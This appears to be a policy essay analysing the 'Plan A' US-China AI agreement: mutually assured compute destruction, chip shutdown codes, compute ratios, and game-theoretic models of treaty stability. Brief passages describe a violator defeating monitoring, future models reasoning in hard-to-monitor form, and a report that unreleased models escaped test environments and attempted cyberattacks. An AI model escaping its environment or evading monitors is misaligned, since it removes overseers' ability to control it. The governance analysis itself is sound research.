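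The secure processors needed for this were still unproven in 2026, and the chips would be in their owner's buildings, where its engineers could spend years looking for a way to run them without a licence. A government might not discover that its veto didn't work until it tried to use it.

### The terms of Plan A

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 without the deal and in 2040 with it.

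The two governments first declare their compute and pause training while they negotiate, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. Training then resumes on condition that all the research is public. Developers publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, and a website shows logs of what the research data centres are doing in real time. (Customers' conversations are supposed to stay private, though the inspection system makes that promise hard to guarantee.)

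Each country regulates its own companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments set a shared limit on model capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If that work fails, they can extend the pause indefinitely.

Because research is public and nobody may race ahead, dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Countries other than the United States and China join as observers with little or no vote. In return, they get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the income from AI. A system of tradeable compute quotas limits each country's economic growth to one doubling a year.

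The enforcement mechanism is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which covers data centres built after the deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each country could gain the power to disable the other's machines in two ways, and that he would use both. The first is a mutual veto, in which each country's chips stop working if the other stops sending them a code. The second, in case someone finds a way around the codes, is to build each country's data centres within the other's reach, with the United States building in a country like Mongolia and China in a country like Canada.

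If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could seize the American sites in Mongolia. The staff would presumably destroy the chips first to stop China from getting them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which China would have to hit with missiles. He hopes that losing distant machines would be painful without starting a world war, though he accepts that it could still start one.

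Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the data centres. In a response collected in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of them there, especially if Canada was chosen as a soft target. Kokotajlo isn't attached to these two countries and expects others to volunteer. A host could get jobs, part-ownership and a view of what the machines are doing. It would also gain power over the machines, because it could seize or destroy them itself. If a treaty counted compute by location, Mongolia might rank as the world's largest holder.

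Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees MACD's bluntness as an advantage. It would let any of perhaps two to five actors shut down AI compute for everyone, including themselves. He prefers this to a system that lets a few actors cut off whomever they dislike while exempting themselves.

### Who would have what after a shutdown

Plan A would greatly reduce the concentration of compute among countries, but MACD would restore it. Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", where MACD wouldn't threaten them, in addition to its active machines. These reserves would be divided among countries as compute was before the deal. The shares in the table come from Forethought.

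| | United States | China | Others | US-China ratio | Herfindahl index for countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 | 0.16–0.37 |
| Stored reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 | 0.65–0.66 |

(The lower index in each row divides "Others" among many small holders, and the higher one counts them as a single holder.)

If both sides destroyed each other's active machines, the American advantage would grow about 5.7-fold, from 1.75:1 to 10:1. Compute would be at least as concentrated among countries as it was at the end of 2025.

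Everyone would also have far less compute than before. Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. If the reserves are as large as countries' stocks before the deal, the United States would keep about 1/4,400 of its compute and China about 1/25,000.

If China punished an American violation, as it is supposed to, it would lose most of the ground it had gained. The United States could get its old lead back by punishing a Chinese violation, so an American president who regretted the deal might be tempted to find one. But China would still have the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology, so it would be stronger than the 10:1 ratio suggests.

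The critic who wrote *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suspects, in the comments under it, that China could be the one tempted instead. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of everyone's machines. Nobody knows which economy would suffer more in the 2030s, and either fear could be enough to keep a government from signing.

Negotiators could divide the reserves more equally, but the United States would then be worse off after a failed deal than if it had never signed. Leaving them at ten to one is also politically difficult. One commentator quoted by thezvi thinks China might accept equality in AI but would reject any deal that made American superiority permanent.

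### How growth in compute would speed up a later race

Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be fast, because compute would have kept growing while the deal held software back. Forethought compares the extra compute to dry tinder stacked inside a city trying to keep out a fire.

The arithmetic begins with Plan A's own compute supplement, which Forethought quotes. The stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 (roughly fivefold), and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040 (between 1.3-fold and twofold). By the start of 2033 there have been three years of fast growth:

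3 × 0.7 ≈ 2 orders of magnitude, or about 100-fold.

One more fast year and six slower ones, at the middle rate of 0.2, add another

0.7 + 6 × 0.2 ≈ 2 orders of magnitude.

Plan A puts the speed-up at fivefold for each order of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude give a speed-up of 25 times (5²) and four give about 600 times (5⁴).

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
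| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times | 14 hours |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If compute grows at the slow end of the range after 2033, research in 2040 is about 240 times as fast, or about 1,600 times as fast at the fast end. The fivefold estimate is also uncertain. Under Cotra's formula, 10,000 times the compute would make research 100 times as fast if research labour stayed the same, and 10,000 times as fast if AI systems on the same chips did all the work. Even at 100 times the speed, a year's progress would take less than four days.

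Forbidden algorithms would build up along with compute. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and the group of governments running the deal, which Plan A calls the Consortium, would forbid the use of those it considered too dangerous. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once.

Whether this objection is decisive depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

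Whether each side should have this power also depends on how likely the agreement is to fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's authors see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes breakdown as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

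### Noticing a violation and acting in time

The faster an intelligence explosion could happen, the less time there would be to respond. If a government needed three days to detect a violation, two to decide what to do and one to destroy the machines, its response would take six days. In 2030 those six days would be a small part of a year-long explosion. In 2033 they would be 40% of it, and in 2040 the explosion would be over during the first day.

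A violator could also prepare for the attack. Forethought describes a violator that first compromises the monitoring system and then starts a secret intelligence explosion. It keeps copying its models and discoveries to safe places, so when the rival destroys its data centres, it has a large head start in the race to rebuild. Millions of expert-level AI systems could help the violator find flaws in the monitoring. Forethought therefore wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though it admits that defenders need to look for the same flaws.

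Kokotajlo expects public research to make detection very fast. He told 80,000 Hours that a company could do what it liked between monthly inspections and could mislead a small group of officials. Rival companies, scientists and foreign governments reading live logs would be much harder to fool, and the rivals would have strong reasons to complain.

Live logs would help most against a company that openly tried something dangerous, and less against a government that falsified them. Tools for checking whether a log matches what the chips did were still immature in 2026. Even if a log appeared within seconds, experts could argue for weeks about whether the experiment it recorded was dangerous.

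Destroying the machines could take too long as well. The violator might secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests banning each country from keeping military forces near its data centres or near the country that hosts them. The United States would then have to keep its forces away from Mongolia and trust China not to seize the sites without cause.

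### A third armed party

MACD is simplest with two countries, but Plan A is meant to help other countries catch up. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres should go once Europe reaches the frontier. If some are within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States can no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone and has to rely on China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. China and Europe could then race ahead together, and the United States couldn't stop them.

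Shutdown codes could solve this problem in a way that geography can't. Every chip in the world could require a code from each major power, so that any of them could stop all the others. But more governments would then be able to shut everything down by mistake or out of malice. If each had a 1% chance a year of doing so, two governments would have a 20% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown between 2029 and 2040, and five would have a 42% chance. (The 1% is only an illustration.)

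Plan A would not give every country this power. Kokotajlo says North Korea, for example, probably shouldn't have it. He expects complicated negotiations over who can destroy what, and thinks they could well fail.

### Whether a government would retaliate

MACD resembles nuclear deterrence, but fear of retaliation has almost the opposite effect on it. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects to be attacked in return, and this restraint keeps the peace. Under MACD, the same fear would discourage a government from destroying a violator's data centres, and if neither side attacks, the violation goes unpunished.

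A government would have reason to retaliate if

p × q × D > L,

where *p* is the chance that the violator's project ends in disaster for that government, *q* is the chance that destroying the data centres would prevent it, *D* is the size of the disaster and *L* is the cost of losing its own machines in return. If *L* is a tenth of *D* and destruction would certainly work, the government should act when it sees more than a 10% chance of disaster. If the violator may already have copied its models to safety and *q* is only one half, the threshold rises to 20%.

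Plan A would make *L* very large. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a citizens' dividend tied to the amount of compute. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation. A president who destroyed China's data centres would expect to lose America's too, and with them most of the population's income.

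Destroying data centres might not be enough, because a violator that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly build new data centres. Forethought argues that MACD would have to cover the factories and robots too, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Plan A confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones, so the targets would at least be easy to find. But Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and Forethought expects vastly greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

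Kokotajlo replies that the losses are supposed to be large. He wants a government to be able to stop a rival that is about to dominate or endanger everyone, but he doesn't want governments destroying one another's compute over a tariff. He accepts that other governments might back down in a borderline case. For example, a new American president might approve a path to superintelligence because some safety research had gone well, and other countries might decide it would probably be fine. But he argues that they would destroy the machines if they feared disaster or American conquest enough.

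This is a fair defence if governments judge the danger correctly and quickly. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. Everyone would then believe *p* was low when it was high, and nobody would retaliate. He thinks several years of slower, public progress would still leave the world better off than it is now. Forethought's arithmetic makes that less certain, because a mistaken approval in 2040 could lead to an explosion within a day.

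To prevent hesitation, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. This would save the time leaders spend deciding and make the threat more credible. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could check it. Governments would also have to trust AI with this decision, even though their lack of full trust in AI would be the reason the deal was still in force.

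### Pausing hardware instead

Forethought leans towards reversing Plan A's approach. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If this deal collapsed, developers would race with roughly the compute they had when it began, and building more would take time. Governments would have little need for MACD because there would be far less new compute to destroy.

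Pausing hardware growth first also leaves governments more room to change course. If they pause hardware and later find that better software is too dangerous, they can build more chips. If they let hardware grow and later find that they can't reliably monitor or destroy it, they have to scrap extremely expensive machines, which would be very unpopular. Forethought therefore thinks it makes sense to start with a hardware pause.

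Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips, however, and a secret project could use them. Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring algorithms that work well only with huge amounts of compute. Developers could also design their software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. These measures would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

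Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with this version, but he gave several reasons for preferring the original. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI are also more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Finally, extra compute can be used to make AI safer. Today's reasoning models write out their steps in readable words, whereas future models may reason in internal numbers that are more efficient but much harder to monitor. If readable reasoning needed ten times the compute, the world could make up the difference in less than 18 months if its stock of compute grew fivefold a year. It would take about five years at the slower growth Plan A expects after 2033, and it would never happen if hardware were frozen.

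*Additional research for Plan A*, from the plan's team, says that limits on compute could be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. That seems right for large sites, since inspectors can see a factory or data centre, unlike an algorithm.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing AI chips, as well as the advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimated that rebuilding everything and training frontier models would then take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to revive a failed deal. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about a secret project with about 100,000 chips. Such a project would give a country little advantage when compute is plentiful, but might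 give it a large one if almost none were left. The commenter thought the project would struggle to replace its chips, which wear out in about five years, and that its robots and factories would be easy to notice.

Freezing hardware would also preserve the gap between countries. If compute were split as Plan A assumes it would be before the deal, the United States would keep ten times as much as China for as long as the freeze lasted. Forethought sees some merit in this because it fears what China would do with a decisive lead. But a freeze would remove one of Plan A's main attractions for China.

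### Settling disputes short of destruction

Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute but very few for deciding how countries may use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes this as a huge gap. In an example it takes from the plan's own story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

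Under the story's general rule, a practice is banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic objects that this only lets powerful countries use force with better information. International agreements normally limit what countries settle by force. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic asks whether Plan A's members, without such a procedure, should expect regular repeats of the Cuban missile crisis.

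A procedure that both the United States and China would accept is hard to design. A vote between the two alone could end in a tie, and neither is likely to let other countries cast the deciding vote. The critic suspects this is why the plan has no procedure.

A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that public research and MACD would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less willing to sign. In the critic's view, governments face an uncertain danger from AI without the deal, but signing it would immediately give their greatest rival the power to cripple their economy, and an unstable leader might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI.

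The critic also argued that a dangerous AI project might be harder to identify than a nuclear launch. Radar can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. The sign of a dangerous AI project might be the judgement of a panel of experts who often disagree. Each side would then be less likely to destroy the other's compute when AI was actually dangerous, and more likely to do so over some other quarrel.

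Many disputes would probably be too small for presidents to take up. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model smoother to use, and academics who suspect that the method has also made the model smarter. By the time a small, overworked American agency has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so everyone lets it go. The commenter doubts that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. A series of such cases could take the world past a dangerous point even if no single case seemed worth destroying a data centre over.

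Kokotajlo expects governments to use ordinary pressure in these cases, such as tariffs and export restrictions. Chip licences could add a step between tariffs and total destruction. For example, the United States might refuse to renew licences at the one Chinese site where the disputed research was happening, while a joint panel had 30 days to decide. The site's owner would lose a month's work, and the rest of China's economy would carry on. But a limited shutdown that does little harm is also much easier to use in a trade dispute, which Plan A was meant to prevent by making destruction so harmful.

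## Whether more equal compute makes an agreement last

An agreement to limit AI lasts only while each side expects to lose by cheating. More equal compute might reassure the weaker side, but it would also make that side better able to break out of the agreement. Formal models of AI races show which assumptions each argument depends on. Researchers chose most of the numbers in these models for illustration, so the dates and percentages below are not forecasts.

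The most direct test is a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026). A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, but both continue safety research and keep adding compute.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

Compute doubles every six months:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

K₀ is the initial compute, *t* is the time in months and *g* is the monthly growth rate, about 0.116. The world's actual stock of compute has been growing more slowly. Research capacity grows only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months.

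A follower that cheats can use its own research and also learn from the leader's. Each month it advances by

a × e^(γt) × r + δ × (L − F).

*L* and *F* are the capabilities of the leader and follower, on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The first term is the follower's own research, where *a* is its initial speed, γ is the monthly growth of research capacity (about 0.058) and *r* is the boost that research gets from better AI. The second term is learning from the leader, where δ is the fraction of the gap that this learning closes each month (10.6% in Gan's main example).

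The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less to learn as the gap closes. With the follower's own research at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ,

where *G* is the gap when the leader stops.

Growing compute shortens the time a follower needs to catch up by cheating, even if both sides have obeyed the agreement so far. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts in month 24 needs 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models is the same throughout, so a government that watched only the models would not notice the change.

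The leader's response window, *w*, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example assumes the leader can restart at once.

### When monitoring costs too much

Gan gives each country four possible payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country | Value in the main example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − h | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival responds too late (B) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − k | 3.2 |
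| Both race (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − k | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (W) | (1 − p₁)Y − h | 0.6 |

*Y* is the value of surviving (1 in the example) and *Z* is the added value of complete strategic control (4). χ is the share of control the country expects if neither side breaks out successfully, here one half. The chances of catastrophe are p₀ if neither country advances (10%), p₁ if one does (20%) and p₂ if both do (40%). Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by *k* (0.8), and pausing lowers it by *h* (0.2).

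Both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of catching it within the response window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only *R*. A country will therefore comply if

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((B − R) ÷ (C − R)).

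ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat, and is about 0.383 here. Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of *m*, and neither will pay more than it gains from cooperation, *C − R*. The agreement can therefore hold only if

ξ ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η.

With η at 27, the right-hand side is about 0.056, so the response window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that point, but the two countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

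| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

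Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries cooperate almost until the pause ends. After month 31.8, a follower that cheated would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

In this model, inspectors catch only 32% of breakouts in time at the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating. Cheating isn't worthwhile on average, but a government would probably want better odds of catching a breakout when its strategic position was at stake. To keep a breakout's chance of success below 10% at the start, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would pay for.

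The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. The example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but Gan's simulation of the race itself puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Giving the follower more compute

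Gan also tests followers with more research capacity of their own. All of them start six months behind. In the first four rows, they also start at the same speed, because followers that do more of their own research learn correspondingly less from the leader.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Compute this would take, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation holds |
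| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 (main example) | 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 | Never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed to deter a follower is inversely proportional to the response window, so this one requires about 2.7 times as much. The last row assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it would catch up faster if it could.

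The strongest formal argument against equalising compute is that giving the follower more chips leaves the leader less time to react if the follower cheats. A pause freezes what each side's AI can do, but a side with more chips can advance faster once it cheats. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with an equally equipped follower could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

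Equal compute would also make a breakout more decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but its research is so slow that the leader still reaches the top of the scale first after restarting. A follower with equal compute could reach the top in about 20 months, before the 36-month pause ended.

Measured by compute, the follower in Gan's main example is much weaker than China. China has about 7% as much compute as the United States when chips are counted by company headquarters, and 14% when they are counted by location. If Chinese researchers used their chips as well as American researchers do, China would fall around the second row or between the second and third. The agreement would then last between 2.5 and about 8 months at the example's monitoring cost. A 5:3 ratio, or the similar ratio in Plan A for 2040, would put China between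 the last two rows, where no agreement starts.

If countries have equally good AI and equal compute, how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement never starts. If it takes 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

The time a follower needs to catch up depends on its own chips, so it shrinks in every case as the follower's compute grows. An agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop this, though a follower with as many chips as the leader would still start with a short catch-up time. An agreed ratio would not stop it if the follower could keep adding chips while the leader added none.

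### What a follower expects to get

Gan's main example gives each country half of the strategic control under an agreement, even though one is six months behind and has far less research capacity. A real follower might fear that a pause would make its inferiority permanent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a simple way to write this fear:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

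where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and the leader's capability is 10 to the follower's 4, the follower's security is −6, and a pause would hold it there.

Gan partly tests this by changing the share of control the follower expects. If the follower expects 45% instead of half, cooperation ends in month 10.8. If it expects 40%, cooperation ends in month 2.9. By the same formulas, a follower that expected 35% would never agree, because deterring it would require a 13.5-month window and the leader has only 12 months.

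Sharing compute might raise the share of control that the follower expects, but Gan does not link the two. The next table does so with invented shares:

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Share of control it expects | Window available (months) | Window needed (months) | Does an agreement start? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% | 35% | 12.0 | 13.5 | No |
| 7% | 45% | 9.1 | 8.9 | Just |
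| 100% | 50% | 4.4 | 6.9 | No |

In this example, some sharing helps the agreement last, but not full equality, because the weakest follower has too little to gain from the agreement and the strongest can break out too quickly. Other assumptions about control could remove or widen the middle row, so the table shows only that the best distribution need not be at either extreme.

Gan's model also leaves out the danger that inspectors reveal secrets useful in war, and includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Suppose this loss of security reduced each country's payoff by 0.3, about an eighth of what it gets from a joint pause. The most that either would spend on monitoring would fall by a fifth, and cooperation would end in about month 12 instead of month 18.9. The effect would be worse for near equals, because they need more monitoring.

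Gan's model has only two parties. If a third joined and each had to pay twice as much to monitor two rivals, the main agreement in the model would never start. The parties could reduce that cost by sharing inspectors, but two of them might still cheat together.

### A model in which equality helps

Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a simpler model of an agreement based on flexHEGs, the proposed secure processors. Two equal blocs can comply or cheat. If one cheats and the other finds out, both race. Complying is worth 1 to each bloc and winning the race is worth *V*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins, the agreement is stable when

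V × (1 − D) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *V* and 10% for *D*. A government would then cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. Fast detection should keep that chance closer to one half, since the rival would soon join the race. But if winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would drop to 56%.

When a race is dangerous enough, a government would not cheat even if it were sure to win. The inequality puts that point at *D* > 1 − 1/*V*, or one third when *V* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*V*, which is correct only when *V* is 2.)

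By the same formula, unequal compute can prevent an agreement. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. If sharing compute cut the leader's chance to 60%, racing would be worth only 0.81. The follower could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

This differs from Gan's result mainly because a different country is tempted to cheat. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, the stronger side is more likely to cheat, so sharing compute reduces the largest temptation. In most of Gan's examples, the follower's window shrinks while the leader's is assumed to stay at 12 months, so a stronger follower never makes cheating less attractive to the leader. Whether equality helps depends a good deal on which side is more likely to cheat and how soon the other would notice.

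An agreement's stability also depends on whether flexHEGs only report what chips are doing or also block forbidden work. If they only report, a party that leaves the agreement can immediately use all its compute for forbidden work. Blocking makes cheating harder, but a state that found a way around it could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think blocking could therefore make a cheater more likely to win, and the agreement less stable, than reporting alone would.

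The paper acknowledges that its model is crude. The model treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as human extinction, although most governments would surely prefer defeat. Correcting this would make cheating more tempting in some cases. The model also has the agreement collapse after any detected violation, whereas real governments might settle a small one by accepting more inspections. Finally, it doesn't let a cheating government with a comfortable lead give up some of that lead to improve safety.

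### Close races and distant ones

Other models also disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on superintelligence between two states. A state will keep to the moratorium while its rival does so if

H ≥ A × (1 − e^(−b)) × P ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

*H* is the harm from losing control of AI, relative to the value of winning safely. *A* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *s*, set at 85%, is the probability that a racing state avoids catastrophe, and *b* is the boost a state gets from racing when its rival has paused.

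A lasting joint pause is easier between equals. In the example of well-informed enemies, where *A* is 1 and *b* is 1.5, equal rivals will both keep the moratorium if they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one has a 90% chance of winning, the weaker state's threshold rises to 3.7 times, because it has little to lose by gambling.

But two equal states will both race if they worry less about losing control. At an *H* of 1.3, for example, both would race, while a leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause even if its rival raced. Equality makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it also makes a failure to agree more dangerous. The model has no inspectors and only one round of decisions, so it can't show how long an agreement would last.

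The effect of more equal compute may also depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is very weak, helping it catch up raises the risk of disaster because it now has a good enough chance of winning to take the risk. Between bitter enemies, a capable state that is somewhat behind is already taking that risk, and the danger falls if it catches up. Sharing compute might therefore make a hostile rivalry safer but a milder one more dangerous.

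Inspections could also change behaviour by revealing how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they learn that they are close. How much this matters depends on what they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead)).

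If decisiveness is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. If decisiveness is 20, the same lead gives an 88% chance, so giving up a little safety to gain it looks worthwhile. Openness usually reduces risk in this model, but not when small leads are highly decisive. An agreement that made compute equal and all holdings public could therefore be most dangerous if it collapsed when a small lead could decide the race.

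There is also some experimental evidence from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played companies competing in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the chance that a winner would lose everything.

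The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. It raised the odds about 1.8-fold when the two players were level and the player had just chosen safety. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on the statistical model. The finding gives some support to the fear that a large gap encourages recklessness. But it came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were not governments and had no treaty.

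### Sharing benefits without sharing breakout capacity

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two identical countries, so their model cannot test whether equality helps. It does show why the prize for coming second matters. Both countries race if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Here *A* is the value of developing artificial general intelligence first, and *B* is the value of coming second. *x* is the chance that a country still comes first if it holds back while its rival speeds up, and *c* is the harm that a rushed programme does to both countries. If *c* is larger, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so each country needs to trust the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is already this kind of trust problem.

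Sharing benefits can move countries from the first situation to the second. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and *x* is 20%. Racing then brings an expected gain of 2.4, so a shared harm of 2 would not deter countries from racing. If the winner had to share enough to make second place worth 6, the gain would fall to 1.2, less than the harm, and both countries could hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when countries choose repeatedly, good returns from careful development in the meantime also make cooperation easier.

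Benefits have a similar effect in Gan's model. Suppose the leader gives the follower benefits worth 0.1 for as long as both comply, so that a joint pause is worth 2.4 to the leader and 2.6 to the follower. The follower then has more to lose by cheating. The leader will spend slightly less on monitoring, but the window needed still falls from 6.9 to 6.1 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 22 instead of month 18.9. If the transfer were 0.3, the leader would be tempted to cheat and the agreement would never start.

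*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the follower gives up one dangerous technology. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement because either side can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

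The kind of resource the leader shares therefore matters as much as the amount. Sharing income, or access to finished models on the leader's servers, can make the agreement more valuable to the follower without adding to its research capacity. Sharing chips or publishing research also shortens the time the follower would need to catch up if it cheated. In Gan's model, a 10% increase in how fast the follower learns from the leader shortens its catch-up time by roughly 0.6 months, about the same as a 10% increase in the speed of its own research.

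## What would bring states to sign, and how an agreement would end

Most models of AI races start with an agreement already in place. To reach one, negotiators must find terms that each government prefers to having no agreement.

### What each party would give up

The United States would give up the most under a cap on national totals, because it has seven to 15 times China's compute. In return, it would get a slower race and less danger of losing control of AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development. The leaders did so after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

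The American government is harder to persuade. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled the AI talks with China, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes this will accept limits only if the limits on China are at least as reliable. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

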